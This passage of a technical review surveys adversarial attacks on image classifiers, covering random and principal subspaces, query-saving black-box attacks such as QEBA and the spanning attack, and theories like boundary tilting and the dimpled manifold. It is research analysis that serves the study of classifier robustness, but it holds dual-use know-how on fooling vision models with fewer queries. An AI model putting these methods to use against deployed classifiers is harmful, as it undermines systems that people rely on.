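- The gradient has length at least β for all but a fraction γ of the images.
- The gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and ε is no larger than αβ/L.

The fooling rate is then at least the fraction of images with D(x) ≤ αε/2, minus δ and γ. For example, if α = 0.4, ε = 2, δ = γ = 0.05, and 80% of the images have D(x) ≤ 0.4, the attacker can fool the classifier on at least 70% of all the images.

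The proof moves the image a distance s against the projected gradient, which lowers f by ρ‖∇f‖s, minus a curvature term of at most Ls²/2. When s is at most ρ‖∇f‖/L, the curvature term cancels at most half of the decrease. This explains both the factor 1/2 and the limit on ε. In general the theorem needs this limit. For example, if the negative region is a ball and the subspace contains only horizontal directions, an image level with the ball can reach it, but an image far above it cannot, however large the budget.

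A second version replaces the limit on curvature with the assumption that the gradient changes by at most θ within some radius. It has no factor 1/2, but lowers α by θ/β. If f is convex and the gradient share never exceeds α, the fooling rate is at most the fraction of images with D(x) ≤ αε, so a poorly aligned subspace limits every attack inside it.

For a random subspace, the theorem uses the fact that ρ is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2). For an ImageNet input with k at 1% of d, ρ falls below 0.09 with probability at most about 0.1%. The guarantee is much weaker for a CIFAR-10 image. With 31 random directions, √(k/d) is again 0.1, but ρ is at least 0.05 with probability about 96%.

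An attacker can do better by collecting gradients from many images, scaling each to length 1, and computing the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. If the first k eigenvalues add up to s, at least a fraction 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the images have a gradient share of α or more. If s = 0.9, at least about 87% of the images have a share of 0.5 or more. These eigenvectors are the principal components of the gradients, which may differ from those of the images.

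### How well the guarantee matches real networks

Dohmatob and colleagues proved that their assumptions hold for certain networks with random inner layers, and for two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. They have no such proof for fully trained networks, and their theory covers only two classes.

Their experiments partly fill the gap. They ran PGD in random subspaces against two-layer networks with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, and against a fully trained LeNet (an early convolutional network) that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s. Over five runs per setting, the fooling rates exceeded the predicted lower bound in all cases. They also did so for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a LeNet trained on adversarial images, which was slightly harder to fool. In a test of the single leading eigenvector of 1,000 gradients on separate images, the fooling rate rose rapidly with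 the budget.

The predicted curves use θ = 0 and an infinite radius, which amounts to treating each network as linear. These predictions happened to hold for the trained networks, which supports the linear picture more than it confirms the theorem's assumptions. The bound can also be far below the real fooling rate, so a low bound does not show that a subspace is safe.

### Recent tests

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, used a random subspace as a control when attacking a DreamerV3 agent that learns from images of 64 by 64 pixels to move a simulated walker. The attack had an L-infinity budget of 24/255 per frame. With 32 random directions out of 12,288, where ρ should be about 0.05, it cut the agent's reward by 6.90%. With 32 directions derived from the agent's own gradients, it cut the reward by 26.07%.

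An attack on all pixel values reached only 12.61%, even though it could have found every perturbation available to the restricted attacks. Its lack of smoothing over time, which the restricted attacks used, does not explain the gap, because the gradient-derived attack reached 26.84% without smoothing. More likely, a few gradient steps per frame are too few to search 12,288 dimensions well, or lowering the agent's forecast of its reward, as this attack does, is an imperfect way to lower the actual reward. Each result is an average over only five episodes. Wang and colleagues did not test principal components of images.

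Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that very few dimensions are enough. In a network with C classes, the loss gradient is a combination of the gradients of the C class scores, so it lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. This is correct for one image at one step of an attack, but in that case a single dimension, the direction of the gradient, is enough. In a deep network the subspace changes with the image and the step, so the argument does not show that one small subspace works for all images.

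For 1,000 images per setting, they treated each colour channel as a matrix and computed how attacks change its singular values. On ImageNet, where the models included a vision transformer, about 70% of the relative changes were near zero. This result describes structure within single images, so it also leaves open how many dimensions the perturbations of different images share.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples also become easier to craft as image resolution rises. When images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the mean squared change per pixel in untargeted attacks fell by a factor of about 15 on one dataset and 5.6 on another. But the number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the L2 length of the perturbations grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, and the attacks became harder by that measure.

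### Where principal subspaces stand

For a principal subspace, k/d alone is not enough to predict whether an attack will succeed, because the subspace's share of the gradient may be above or below the random baseline of √(k/d). If all the components are divided into groups of k, the squared shares average exactly k/d, so if one group is above the baseline, another must be below it.

The leading components may have a larger or smaller share of the gradient than the same number of random directions. The low-frequency attack by Guo, Frank and Weinberger suggested that smooth cosine waves, which resemble the leading components, have about five times the random share. But a classifier that relies on low-variance detail has most of its gradient in the trailing components. In the worked example with three components, the first two had a gradient share of 0.39, compared with about 0.82 for a random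 pair of directions.

Fawzi, Godfrey, Dohmatob, Wang, Liu and their colleagues did not measure this share for the principal components of images. A simple way to measure it would be to compute the share for a few hundred held-out images and compare it with √(k/d). The bound for gradient eigenvectors would then also apply to principal components, with s as the average squared share, because its proof works for any fixed subspace.

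## Does a subspace taken from images reduce the queries an attacker needs?

A subspace taken from images reduces the queries an attacker needs, at least for the convolutional networks that researchers have tested. Restricting the search to combinations of 1,000 ordinary photographs cut the average number of queries by a third to more than a half for attacks that estimate gradients or directions. In the one comparison with a random subspace of about the same size, the random subspace did not reduce the number of queries. The reduction depends on how much of the gradient the subspace contains relative to its number of dimensions.

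### Why gradient estimates get worse with dimension

A black-box attacker who can read the model's probabilities can measure the slope of the loss along any direction u of length 1. This takes two queries, one on each side of the image:

[L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h ≈ g·u

Measuring the slope along every pixel value takes too many queries, so most attacks measure it along a small number B of random directions, multiply each direction by its slope, and add the results. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the sum is the projection of the gradient g onto the subspace they span.

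The usual measure of a gradient estimate is its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For an estimate from B random directions in d dimensions, the cosine is about √(B/d). With 50 directions, which take 100 queries, an ImageNet estimate has a cosine of about 0.018, so a step along it raises the loss by about 1.8% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many directions, and the number needed to keep it constant as images grow is proportional to d.

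The convergence results that *AutoZOOM* (2018) cites have the same form. For convex losses, the remaining error after T steps is of order √(d/T), so T must also grow in proportion to d to keep the error fixed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that gradient-estimating attacks typically still need many queries, and that high-dimensional images remain difficult, particularly under an L-infinity budget.

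*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes an early remedy, measuring slopes only along principal components. This gives the projected gradient exactly, so its cosine with the full gradient equals the gradient share ρ. An attacker who can't make two queries per component can sample random combinations of components instead, but the estimate is less accurate.

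### The QEBA bound

In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculated how accurate such an estimate is when the attacker sees only the winning class. Their attack aims for a particular wrong class, the target. Let S be the target's score minus the highest score of any other class. The attacker can't read S, but knows it is positive if the target wins and negative if another class does. At an image on the boundary, where S is zero, the attacker adds a tiny nudge along a random direction u from a k-dimensional subspace and records φ = +1 if the target wins and φ = −1 if it doesn't. The estimated gradient is the average of φu over B such queries.

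For very small nudges and directions at right angles to each other, the expected cosine similarity is

c · ρ · √(B/k)

where c depends only on k and lies between 2/π and 1. For large k it is close to √(2/π), or about 0.80.

The formula follows in a few steps:

- Inside the subspace, describe the gradient's direction by its coordinates along the B query directions and k − B further ones. On average, each coordinate has a size of about 0.80/√k.
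- Each query reveals the sign of one coordinate, so every term of the sum points to the correct side. The dot product of the sum with the gradient's direction is the total size of the B coordinates, about 0.80 · B/√k.
- The sum of B directions at right angles has length √B. Dividing by it gives a cosine of 0.80 · √(B/k) with the projected gradient.
- The projected gradient has a cosine of ρ with the full gradient, and multiplying by ρ gives the result.

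With larger nudges, the curvature of the boundary can produce a wrong sign along directions almost parallel to the boundary. The theorem includes a lower bound that allows for this. The printed bound is somewhat too high because it compares the curvature with the full length of the gradient, although only the part inside the subspace affects the queries. The formula for tiny nudges doesn't depend on this.

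An attacker who samples from all d dimensions has k = d and ρ = 1, which gives a cosine of c√(B/d). The values of c are nearly equal when both dimensions are large, so the subspace gives a better estimate if

ρ/√k > 1/√d, or ρ² > k/d

The threshold equals the random baseline from the previous section, so a random subspace doesn't change the quality of the estimate on average. Because the squared cosine is proportional to B, the unrestricted attacker needs ρ²d/k times as many queries as the attacker restricted to the subspace to get an equally good estimate.

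In an example from Li and colleagues with B = 100 and an ImageNet input, the expected cosine is about 0.02 without a restriction. They report that a subspace with 9,408 dimensions, 1/16 of the total, had a gradient share of 0.5. The square of that share, 0.25, is four times 1/16, so the estimate should be as good as an unrestricted one with 400 queries. They state that the cosine rises to about 0.06, but their formula gives at most 0.052, with c = 1. With the more accurate value of 0.80, it gives about 0.041, which is still twice the unrestricted figure.

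The subspace's advantage shrinks when the attacker can make many queries per step, because the cosine from queries in the subspace can never exceed ρ. In this example, 9,408 queries in the subspace would give a cosine of about 0.4, and more queries could not raise it above 0.5. An unrestricted attacker needs about 37,600 queries to reach 0.4 but can exceed 0.5 with more.

### A check with random directions

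In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) tried random subspaces. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they drew m random directions at right angles to each other and searched only among combinations of them. They attacked a wide residual network (a convolutional network with unusually many channels per layer) using at most 2,000 queries per image. They estimated gradients with a "bandit" method, which updates a running estimate after every pair of queries, and used these estimates to take projected gradient descent (PGD) steps.

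Above m = 500, the failure rate and the mean and median query counts barely changed. At m = 2,000 the failure rate was about 10%, similar to the same attack's rate in all 3,072 dimensions. Yan and colleagues took this as evidence that the problem has fewer dimensions than it seems to. But the formula for random subspaces predicts the same flat curve even without such structure, because ρ² falls exactly as fast as k/d. Yan and colleagues also noted that the query count at m = 2,000 was still high, so the random directions had saved few queries.

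If their PGD steps used the sign of the estimate, as the steps in their main attack do, the perturbation was not confined to the subspace either. The experiment would then test only whether the estimate can come from fewer dimensions.

### Three subspaces in QEBA

QEBA extends an earlier attack, HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA). It starts from an image of the wrong class the attacker wants and finds a point on the class boundary between that image and the one under attack. It then repeatedly estimates the gradient with 100 queries, moves along the estimate, and uses binary search to return to the boundary closer to the image under attack. The two methods differ only in the source of the random directions used to estimate the gradient. QEBA's final perturbation is not confined to its subspace, because it contains a faint remnant of the starting image.

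Li and colleagues tried three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions:

- **Spatial:** draw random numbers on a grid of 56 by 56 pixels with three colours, and enlarge it smoothly to 224 by 224.
- **Frequency:** combine the 56 by 56 lowest-frequency cosine waves in each colour channel.
- **PCA:** combine the leading principal components of gradients from surrogate models.

The PCA version uses the principal components of gradients, not of images. For each image, Li and colleagues averaged the gradients of five networks, including ResNet-50 and VGG16, then applied an approximate PCA algorithm to the averages. They report using 280,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, but that set has only 50,000, so one of the two details is probably wrong.

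The target was a ResNet-18, and each method attacked 50 ImageNet images. The table shows the share of attacks that reached a given mean squared change per pixel value. A change of 0.001 corresponds to an L2 length of 12.3, and 0.0001 to 3.9.

| Mean squared change | Queries | HSJA | Spatial | Frequency | PCA of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
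| 0.001 | 20,000 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

All three subspaces beat HSJA at both sizes. At 0.0001, they achieved about as much with 10,000 queries as HSJA did with 20,000. At 0.001, they needed slightly more than half as many queries as HSJA, since 5,000 queries in a subspace reached 0.36 to 0.42 and HSJA reached 0.50 with 10,000. Both reductions are smaller than the fourfold one in the worked example, which covers only a single gradient estimate. A full attack also uses queries for binary search and takes many steps along a curved boundary.

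At a looser limit of 0.01, the subspaces helped only at first. After 5,000 queries, all three had reached 0.86 and HSJA had reached 0.76, but after 10,000 the four methods were between 0.96 and 1.00. A second test, on a network that recognises 100 people from their faces, was easier for every method. In that test, at the strictest limit, the subspaces reached 0.90 to 0.96 after 5,000 queries, compared with 0.76 for HSJA.

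The PCA version did no better than the other two, although it required by far the most preparation. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients are too few to find good components in 150,528 dimensions. With 50 images per test, a difference of 0.02 is a single image, so the results in the table are too imprecise to rank the three subspaces. The cosine waves resemble the leading components of photographs, so the frequency result suggests that those components would save a similar number of queries, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

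### Sampling inside the span of photographs

In *Spanning Attack*, Lu Wang and colleagues (2020) took the subspace directly from images. The attacker collects about 1,000 unlabelled images and searches for a perturbation only within their span, the set of all their linear combinations. Preparing this subspace requires no surrogate model and no queries.

The subspace is closely related to PCA, although the images are not centred. The span of 1,000 images normally contains all 999 of their principal components with nonzero variance, plus one direction from the mean image. The span has 1,000 dimensions, 0.66% as many as an ImageNet input.

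The attacker first computes 1,000 orthonormal basis vectors from the images, then runs an existing black-box attack with random combinations of these vectors in place of random pixel patterns. Nothing else changes, so the method works with any attack that relies on random directions.

### Why the span of the data might be enough

Two theorems motivate the method. The first concerns nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare an image with stored training images and choose the most common class among the closest ones. The answer depends only on which training images are closer than others. For two of them, a and b,

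‖x + δ − a‖² − ‖x + δ − b‖² = ‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² − 2δ·(a − b)

The perturbation δ affects the answer only through its dot product with a − b. Any part of δ at right angles to all the training images therefore has no effect, and removing it makes δ shorter, so the smallest adversarial perturbation lies in the span of the training images.

The second theorem covers linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Training produces a weight vector that is a weighted sum of training images. The shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class is parallel to this vector, so it also lies in the span of the training images.

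Lu Wang and colleagues point out that nobody knows under what conditions the smallest adversarial perturbation for a neural network lies in the span of the training data, and that finding this perturbation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. For fully connected networks, there is a partial argument that the perturbation lies in the span. With plain gradient descent, every update to the first layer's weights is a combination of training images, so only the random starting weights can move the input gradient out of the span. This argument fails for convolutional networks because their filters learn from small patches at every position.

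Even where the theorems apply, they don't justify using only 1,000 images. The evidence that such a small sample is enough comes from the experiments. ImageNet has more than a million training images, which very probably span all 150,528 dimensions, and in that case the theorems exclude no direction. The theorems are also about the model's own training data, whereas the attacker uses other images.

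### Results of the spanning attack

The experiments used untargeted attacks on ImageNet images, with an L2 budget of about 12.27 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The subspace came from 1,000 validation images, none of which were attacked. Attacks that use the model's output probabilities were tested on 1,000 other images, and attacks that use only the top class were tested on 100. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the original attack first and the spanning version second.

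| Attack | Output it uses | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | probabilities | 0.971 → 0.991 | 590 → 330 | 358 → 205 |
| SPSA | probabilities | 0.972 → 0.991 | 585 → 331 | 358 → 205 |
| Boundary | winning class | 0.720 → 0.880 | 4,134 → 3,198 | 3,291 → 2,570 |
| Sign-OPT | winning class | 0.970 → 1.000 | 2,392 → 1,053 | 2,143 → 647 |

RGF estimates gradients from random Gaussian directions, and SPSA estimates them from directions made of random signs. Sign-OPT searches for the direction in which the class boundary is closest. The boundary attack moves randomly along the boundary without estimating a gradient. Its query count fell the least, by 23% on average.

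Results were similar on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, where mean queries fell by 33% and 49% for RGF, and by 49% and 58% for Sign-OPT. Success rates rose or stayed the same in every case. The query averages include only successful attacks, so the spanning version's averages cover some difficult images on which the original attack failed, which makes the savings look smaller than they are. All three networks date from 2014 to 2017, but in 2026 Liu and colleagues also reduced queries against a vision transformer, using a learned subspace.

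The bound for QEBA can be used to estimate roughly the gradient share needed for these savings. A random subspace of 1,000 dimensions would have a gradient share of ρ ≈ 0.081. If each step's progress is proportional to the cosine of the estimate, cutting RGF's queries by a factor of 1.8 on ResNet-50 requires a share of only about 0.15. Perturbations confined to the span would then have to be about seven times as long as the shortest unrestricted ones. An L2 budget of 12.27 is large enough to allow this, but a much smaller budget might not be. Lu Wang and colleagues found an advantage at every budget they tried.

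### Does it matter which images span the subspace?

Lu Wang and colleagues repeated the RGF attack on ResNet-50 with other subspaces.

| Subspace | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original attack) | 0.971 | 590 | 358 |
| 1,000 ImageNet images | 0.991 | 330 | 205 |
| ImageNet images from only 50 classes | 0.991 | 317 | 205 |
| Flickr8k photographs | 0.990 | 318 | 205 |
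| Images of random pixel values | 0.960 | 654 | 358 |

The random subspace was slightly worse than no restriction, which fits the theory. A random subspace does not improve the gradient estimate, and it requires perturbations about 12 times as long as the shortest unrestricted ones. Reducing the number of dimensions did not help by itself, so the photographs' advantage must come from something they contain.

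The subject matter of the images used to build the subspace seems to make little difference. Photographs from Flickr8k, a separate collection, worked as well as images from ImageNet itself, and so did a sample from 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An attacker therefore doesn't need images from the model's training distribution, at least when the model classifies everyday photographs.

A subspace taken from photographs probably saves queries because all photographs are smooth. QEBA's cosine waves are also smooth, and they saved queries without any photographs. The missing control is a set of random patterns with the same power at each frequency as photographs. If these patterns saved as many queries, smoothness alone would explain the saving, and attackers would not need to collect images.

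Lu Wang and colleagues also varied the number of images from 100 to 1,000, and larger sets gave better results throughout. About 400 images were enough to beat the original attack. They expect performance to peak with some larger number of images and then decline, because once the subspace includes all 150,528 dimensions, the attack is the same as the original.

### A weak test of the leading directions

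The photographs vary much more along some directions than others, so the leading directions might account for the reduction in queries. To test this, Lu Wang and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the 1,000 uncentred images and ordered the singular vectors from largest to smallest singular value. They then ran RGF with only the top 800 vectors and with only the bottom 800.

Attacks with the top 800 vectors needed 354 queries on average, compared with 299 for the bottom 800 and 330 for the full set. The success rate was 0.991 for all three. The median was 154 queries with the bottom vectors and 205 with the other two sets. All the RGF medians equal a whole number of 51-query rounds plus one extra query, so the typical attack took three rounds with the bottom vectors and four with the others.

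The experiment is too weak to support Lu Wang and colleagues' interpretation that adversarial perturbations are more likely to point away from the data manifold than along it. The top set contains ranks 1 to 800 and the bottom set contains ranks 201 to 1,000. They share 600 vectors, so the experiment compares only the first 200 with the last 200, and the shared vectors dilute any difference. The first vector is also not a principal component, because the images were not centred.

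The word "bottom" is misleading too. Every vector in the experiment is a combination of photographs, and even rank 1,000 is near the start of a list that could have 150,528 entries. The bottom 800 rank low only within this small sample, which contains few of the fine-grained patterns that make up most of the full space. The result suggests that the first 200 directions are less useful than the next 800, but it is almost no evidence about the other 149,528.

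### Taking the directions from surrogate models

An attacker with surrogate models can use a much smaller subspace, spanned by the models' gradients at the current image. Yan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with up to nine surrogate networks. Less of the target's true gradient lay outside this subspace than outside one spanned by the same number of random directions, and the attacks failed less often.

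Computing all the surrogate gradients at every step would be slow, so the full attack uses one surrogate at a time, chosen at random. It computes that surrogate's gradient at the current image and uses two queries to test whether adding or subtracting it improves the running estimate of the target's gradient. It then moves every pixel value up or down according to the sign of the estimate. To get more varied directions from a few surrogates, the attack also switches off random parts of each network before computing the gradient.

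The next table compares this with the bandit method, which uses no surrogate. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

| Target | Mean queries | Median queries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 713 → 392 | 266 → 60 | 1.2% → 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS | 373 → 250 | 128 → 58 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 1,160 → 555 | 610 → 184 | 1.2% → 0.7% |
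| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 887 → 462 | 222 → 96 | 4.2% → 1.1% |
| ImageNet, PNAS-Net | 1,437 → 680 | 552 → 160 | 12.1% → 4.2% |
| ImageNet, SENet | 1,055 → 456 | 300 → 66 | 6.4% → 1.9% |

The mean number of queries fell by between about a third and a little over half, similar to the drop for the spanning attack with RGF and Sign-OPT. The medians fell further, by 55% to 78%, probably because a surrogate's gradient already gives a good direction for many images. The two sets of results come from different attacks, budgets and targets, so they don't show which source of directions is better.

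Lu Wang and colleagues compared the two methods directly, but under conditions that favoured their own. They gave Yan and colleagues' method 1,000 labelled images to train its surrogates. Against ResNet-50, it succeeded on only 58.7% of images, and its successful attacks needed 641 queries on average. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the surrogates, since 1,000 images are far too few to train a reliable ImageNet classifier, although they are enough to span a useful subspace.

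## Which change a classifier's answer more easily, leading or trailing components?

The answer depends on how one measures a change. For an equal change in pixel values, the middle components have the largest effect in the networks that researchers have measured. If each change is measured in standard deviations of the image data, the leading components probably have the largest effect. Some papers that seem to contradict each other use different measures or compare groups with very different numbers of components.

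### Pixel units and standard deviations

In the earlier example with three components, moving one unit along each component separately changes the margin by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5, so the third component has the largest effect. But the components have variances of 100, 9 and 0.25, so one unit is two standard deviations along the third component and only a tenth of one along the first. Moving one standard deviation along each instead changes the margin by 2, 1.8 and 0.75, so the first component has the largest effect.

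The effect of component i is gᵢ per unit and gᵢ√λᵢ per standard deviation. If the gradient grows from leading to trailing components, but more slowly than 1/√λᵢ, trailing components have more effect per unit and leading components have more effect per standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 4.7 between ranks 20 and 200, so a network whose gradient is three times as large at rank 200 as at rank 20 would show this pattern between those two ranks.

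*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) explains that in a linear classifier, a component with little variance needs a large weight to influence the score as much as a component with a lot of variance. In the paper's experiment, the first component was by far the most useful for classification because it lined up with the difference between the class means, but many low-variance components still had large weights.

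### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) make the best-known argument for trailing components in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They start from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closer. Its weight vector points from one class mean to the other, so the shortest perturbation that changes its answer makes the image look more like the other class. Other linear classifiers have weight vectors at some angle to this one, and Tanay and Griffin use that angle to measure how strong a classifier's adversarial examples are.

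A classifier can have a large angle and still classify well. The construction has three steps:

- Take a boundary that separates the two classes.
- Choose a direction z in which the images have very little variance, at right angles to the line between the class means.
- Rotate the weight vector towards z.

The images barely extend along z, so almost all of them stay on the same side of the boundary. But the boundary now runs close to the cloud of images and nearly parallel to it, so a short step along z crosses the boundary.

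For Gaussian data, the fraction of images that change class when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

[arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁)] / π

where r is the standard deviation along z divided by the standard deviation along the untilted weight direction. In Tanay and Griffin's example, r is 0.001 and the tilt goes from 9 to 81 degrees. Only 0.2% of the images change class. For an image with no component along z, however, the distance to the boundary shrinks by a factor of about six.

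This shows that tilted boundaries can exist, but not that training produces them. Tanay and Griffin attribute them to overfitting. They demonstrate this with artificial images whose left half is noise and whose right half is black for one class and white for the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and trained support vector machines. With regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the boundary's tilt was about 3 degrees. Without it, the tilt was about 87 degrees. The unregularised classifier fitted even the noise images perfectly, and barely visible fine-grained perturbations fooled it.

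They then separated handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST with seven strengths of regularisation. The angle ranged from about 4 degrees with the strongest to 83 degrees with the weakest. To find which components the weights shifted towards, they set aside the line between the class means, computed principal components in the remaining 783 dimensions, and grouped these into 27 blocks of 29. With weak regularisation, the weights shifted towards low-variance blocks and the test error rose. The weights never shifted into the last five blocks, where the images have no variance, because tilting in those directions can't help to fit the training data.

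In the classifier with the lowest test error, by contrast, the weight in each block closely followed the block's standard deviation. Outside the line between the means, this classifier was therefore more sensitive to leading components by either measure. In this experiment, sensitivity to trailing components resulted from poor regularisation.

Preprocessing can also make a classifier sensitive to trailing components. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every component to variance 1 before training, the test error was only 1.5%, but the weight vector was almost exactly perpendicular to the line between the class means. A perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸, too small for an ordinary image file to store, changed the classifier's answer. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in components that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified those traces.

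### The dimpled manifold

Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have a curved version of the same problem, but they tested only linear classifiers. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a related account for deep networks, in which training first pulls the decision boundary close to the data manifold, then pushes shallow dents into it so that each training image falls on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is then roughly perpendicular to the manifold. A steep gradient in that direction makes training easier because shallow dents are then enough to separate the classes.

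To test this, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and then approximated the manifold around each test image with a flat surface. They projected PGD perturbations onto this surface. They also ran some attacks confined to the surface and others confined to the directions perpendicular to it. All lengths are L2 norms in pixel units.

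| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Length of on-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Length of off-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The perturbations are nearly at right angles to the manifold, as is almost any direction in a space with so many dimensions. Their on-manifold part was smaller than expected for a random direction on CIFAR-10, but larger on MNIST and ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can solve it, but this doesn't explain the ImageNet result.

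The confined attacks show the same pattern. The on-manifold attacks did better on MNIST and ImageNet, and worse on CIFAR-10, than attacks in a random subspace of the same dimension would have. The off-manifold attacks needed almost no extra length, which is unsurprising because they kept more than 95% of the dimensions.

Experiments with synthetic images support the account more strongly. Shamir and colleagues generated images of 3,072 numbers each from 128 underlying numbers. A random direction in this setup has a ratio of 4.9. When the images formed a curved surface, the perturbations had a ratio of 33 for one type of curve and 18 for another, so they pointed away from the surface far more than chance predicts. When the images filled a flat subspace, the ratio was 1.0001, and the perturbations stayed almost entirely inside it. The manifold's curvature therefore seems to matter. A principal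 subspace is flat, so the trailing components of real photographs contain some of the manifold's bends as well as directions that lead away from it.

### Leaving the manifold without a classifier

*Principal Component Adversarial Example* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2020) also explains adversarial examples as perturbations at right angles to the manifold's tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the manifold at the image. PCA is well suited to finding such directions because, if the leading components of a group of similar images approximate the tangent plane, the trailing components are at right angles to it.

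Their method uses PCA to generate adversarial examples without a trained classifier. They report that these examples transfer between models about as well as those made using a classifier, and withstand defences better than those from previous methods.

Being at right angles to the manifold can't be enough by itself, because random noise is also nearly at right angles to it and rarely fools a classifier. A perturbation that transfers must use particular directions that many classifiers respond to. Shamir and colleagues hope that the common shape of the manifold will explain why classifiers respond to the same directions, but they list transfer as the main question their account leaves open.

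*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the off-manifold part of a perturbation depends on the surrogate model and fails to transfer to other models. Its attack applies an operation such as resizing or reducing the number of colour levels to the perturbed image before the surrogate computes the loss. Resizing removes fine detail and so favours leading components, but reducing the colour levels doesn't select a principal subspace.

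Both papers could be right, because directions derived from the images may affect many classifiers, while the off-manifold part of one surrogate's gradient may be specific to that network. Comparing perturbations of equal L2 length from leading, middle and trailing components on the same unseen networks would test this explanation.

### Directions that both classify and fail

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) challenge the off-manifold view in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, arguing that networks are most vulnerable along the directions they use to classify natural images.

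They derived these directions from the network. For each class, they took images of other classes and moved each to the class boundary with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the network. They measured how the boundary curves at each point, averaged the results, and computed the eigenvectors of the average. A large enough step pushed most images into the class along directions with strong positive curvature, and out of it along directions with strong negative curvature. Steps along flat directions had almost no effect.

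Jetley and colleagues then projected the images onto subspaces spanned by these directions. In many cases, the network needed only a relatively small number of strongly curved directions to classify most of the images it normally gets right. The subspaces that mattered for classification also contained most of the length of several kinds of adversarial perturbation. A simpler method, taking the singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations, gave similar classification results. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to different subspaces on MNIST and CIFAR images, it needed the smallest perturbations in the subspaces where the images had large projections.

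This contradicts the idea that attacks work only by leaving the range of natural variation. But it is only indirect evidence that leading components change a classifier's answer more easily, because Jetley and colleagues chose directions by the network's response, not by the variance of the images. A direction that the network responds to strongly could lie anywhere in the list of principal components.

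They also dispute that overfitting is the cause. Accuracy on training and test images was nearly identical along the most curved directions, so what the network had learned there generalized to new images. Accuracy on the two sets diverged only along less important directions. Tanay and Griffin's explanation therefore fits their linear classifiers better than these deep networks.

One of their experiments on ImageNet comes closer to comparing coarse and fine patterns. They shrank images from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarged them again, which leaves about 19% of the dimensions. The images kept 97% of their average length, while DeepFool perturbations made for AlexNet kept 59%, or about 35% of their squared length. So the perturbations were much finer than the images but coarser than random noise, which would keep at most about 19% of its squared length.

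The perturbations changed the label of 100% of images before the resizing and about 42% after it. Making the remaining perturbations ten times as long raised the share to 88%. The resizing also lowered the networks' accuracy on unattacked images from 57.75% to 48.10%, so the discarded detail had been useful for classification too.

### Measurements along principal components

Li, Cheng and colleagues made the most direct measurements in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (2020). They computed how much of a network's squared gradient lies in the first principal components of the images, and did the same for the smallest L2 perturbations that their attack found on CIFAR-10. The two curves were almost identical, so the gradient is a good guide to where these perturbations lie.

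The table groups their figures for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet into ranges of components. The random share is each group's share of all dimensions, assuming ImageNet inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. The last two columns estimate the effect of a typical component in each group, with the first group set to 1.

| Components | Share of image variance | Share of squared gradient | Random share | Effect per pixel unit | Effect per standard deviation |
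|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| 1–300 | 96.85% | 4.0% | 9.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 301–800 | 2.55% | 23.3% | 16.3% | 1.9 | 0.24 |
| 801–3,072 | 0.60% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| 1–400 | 90% | 2.0% | 0.27% | 1 | 1 |
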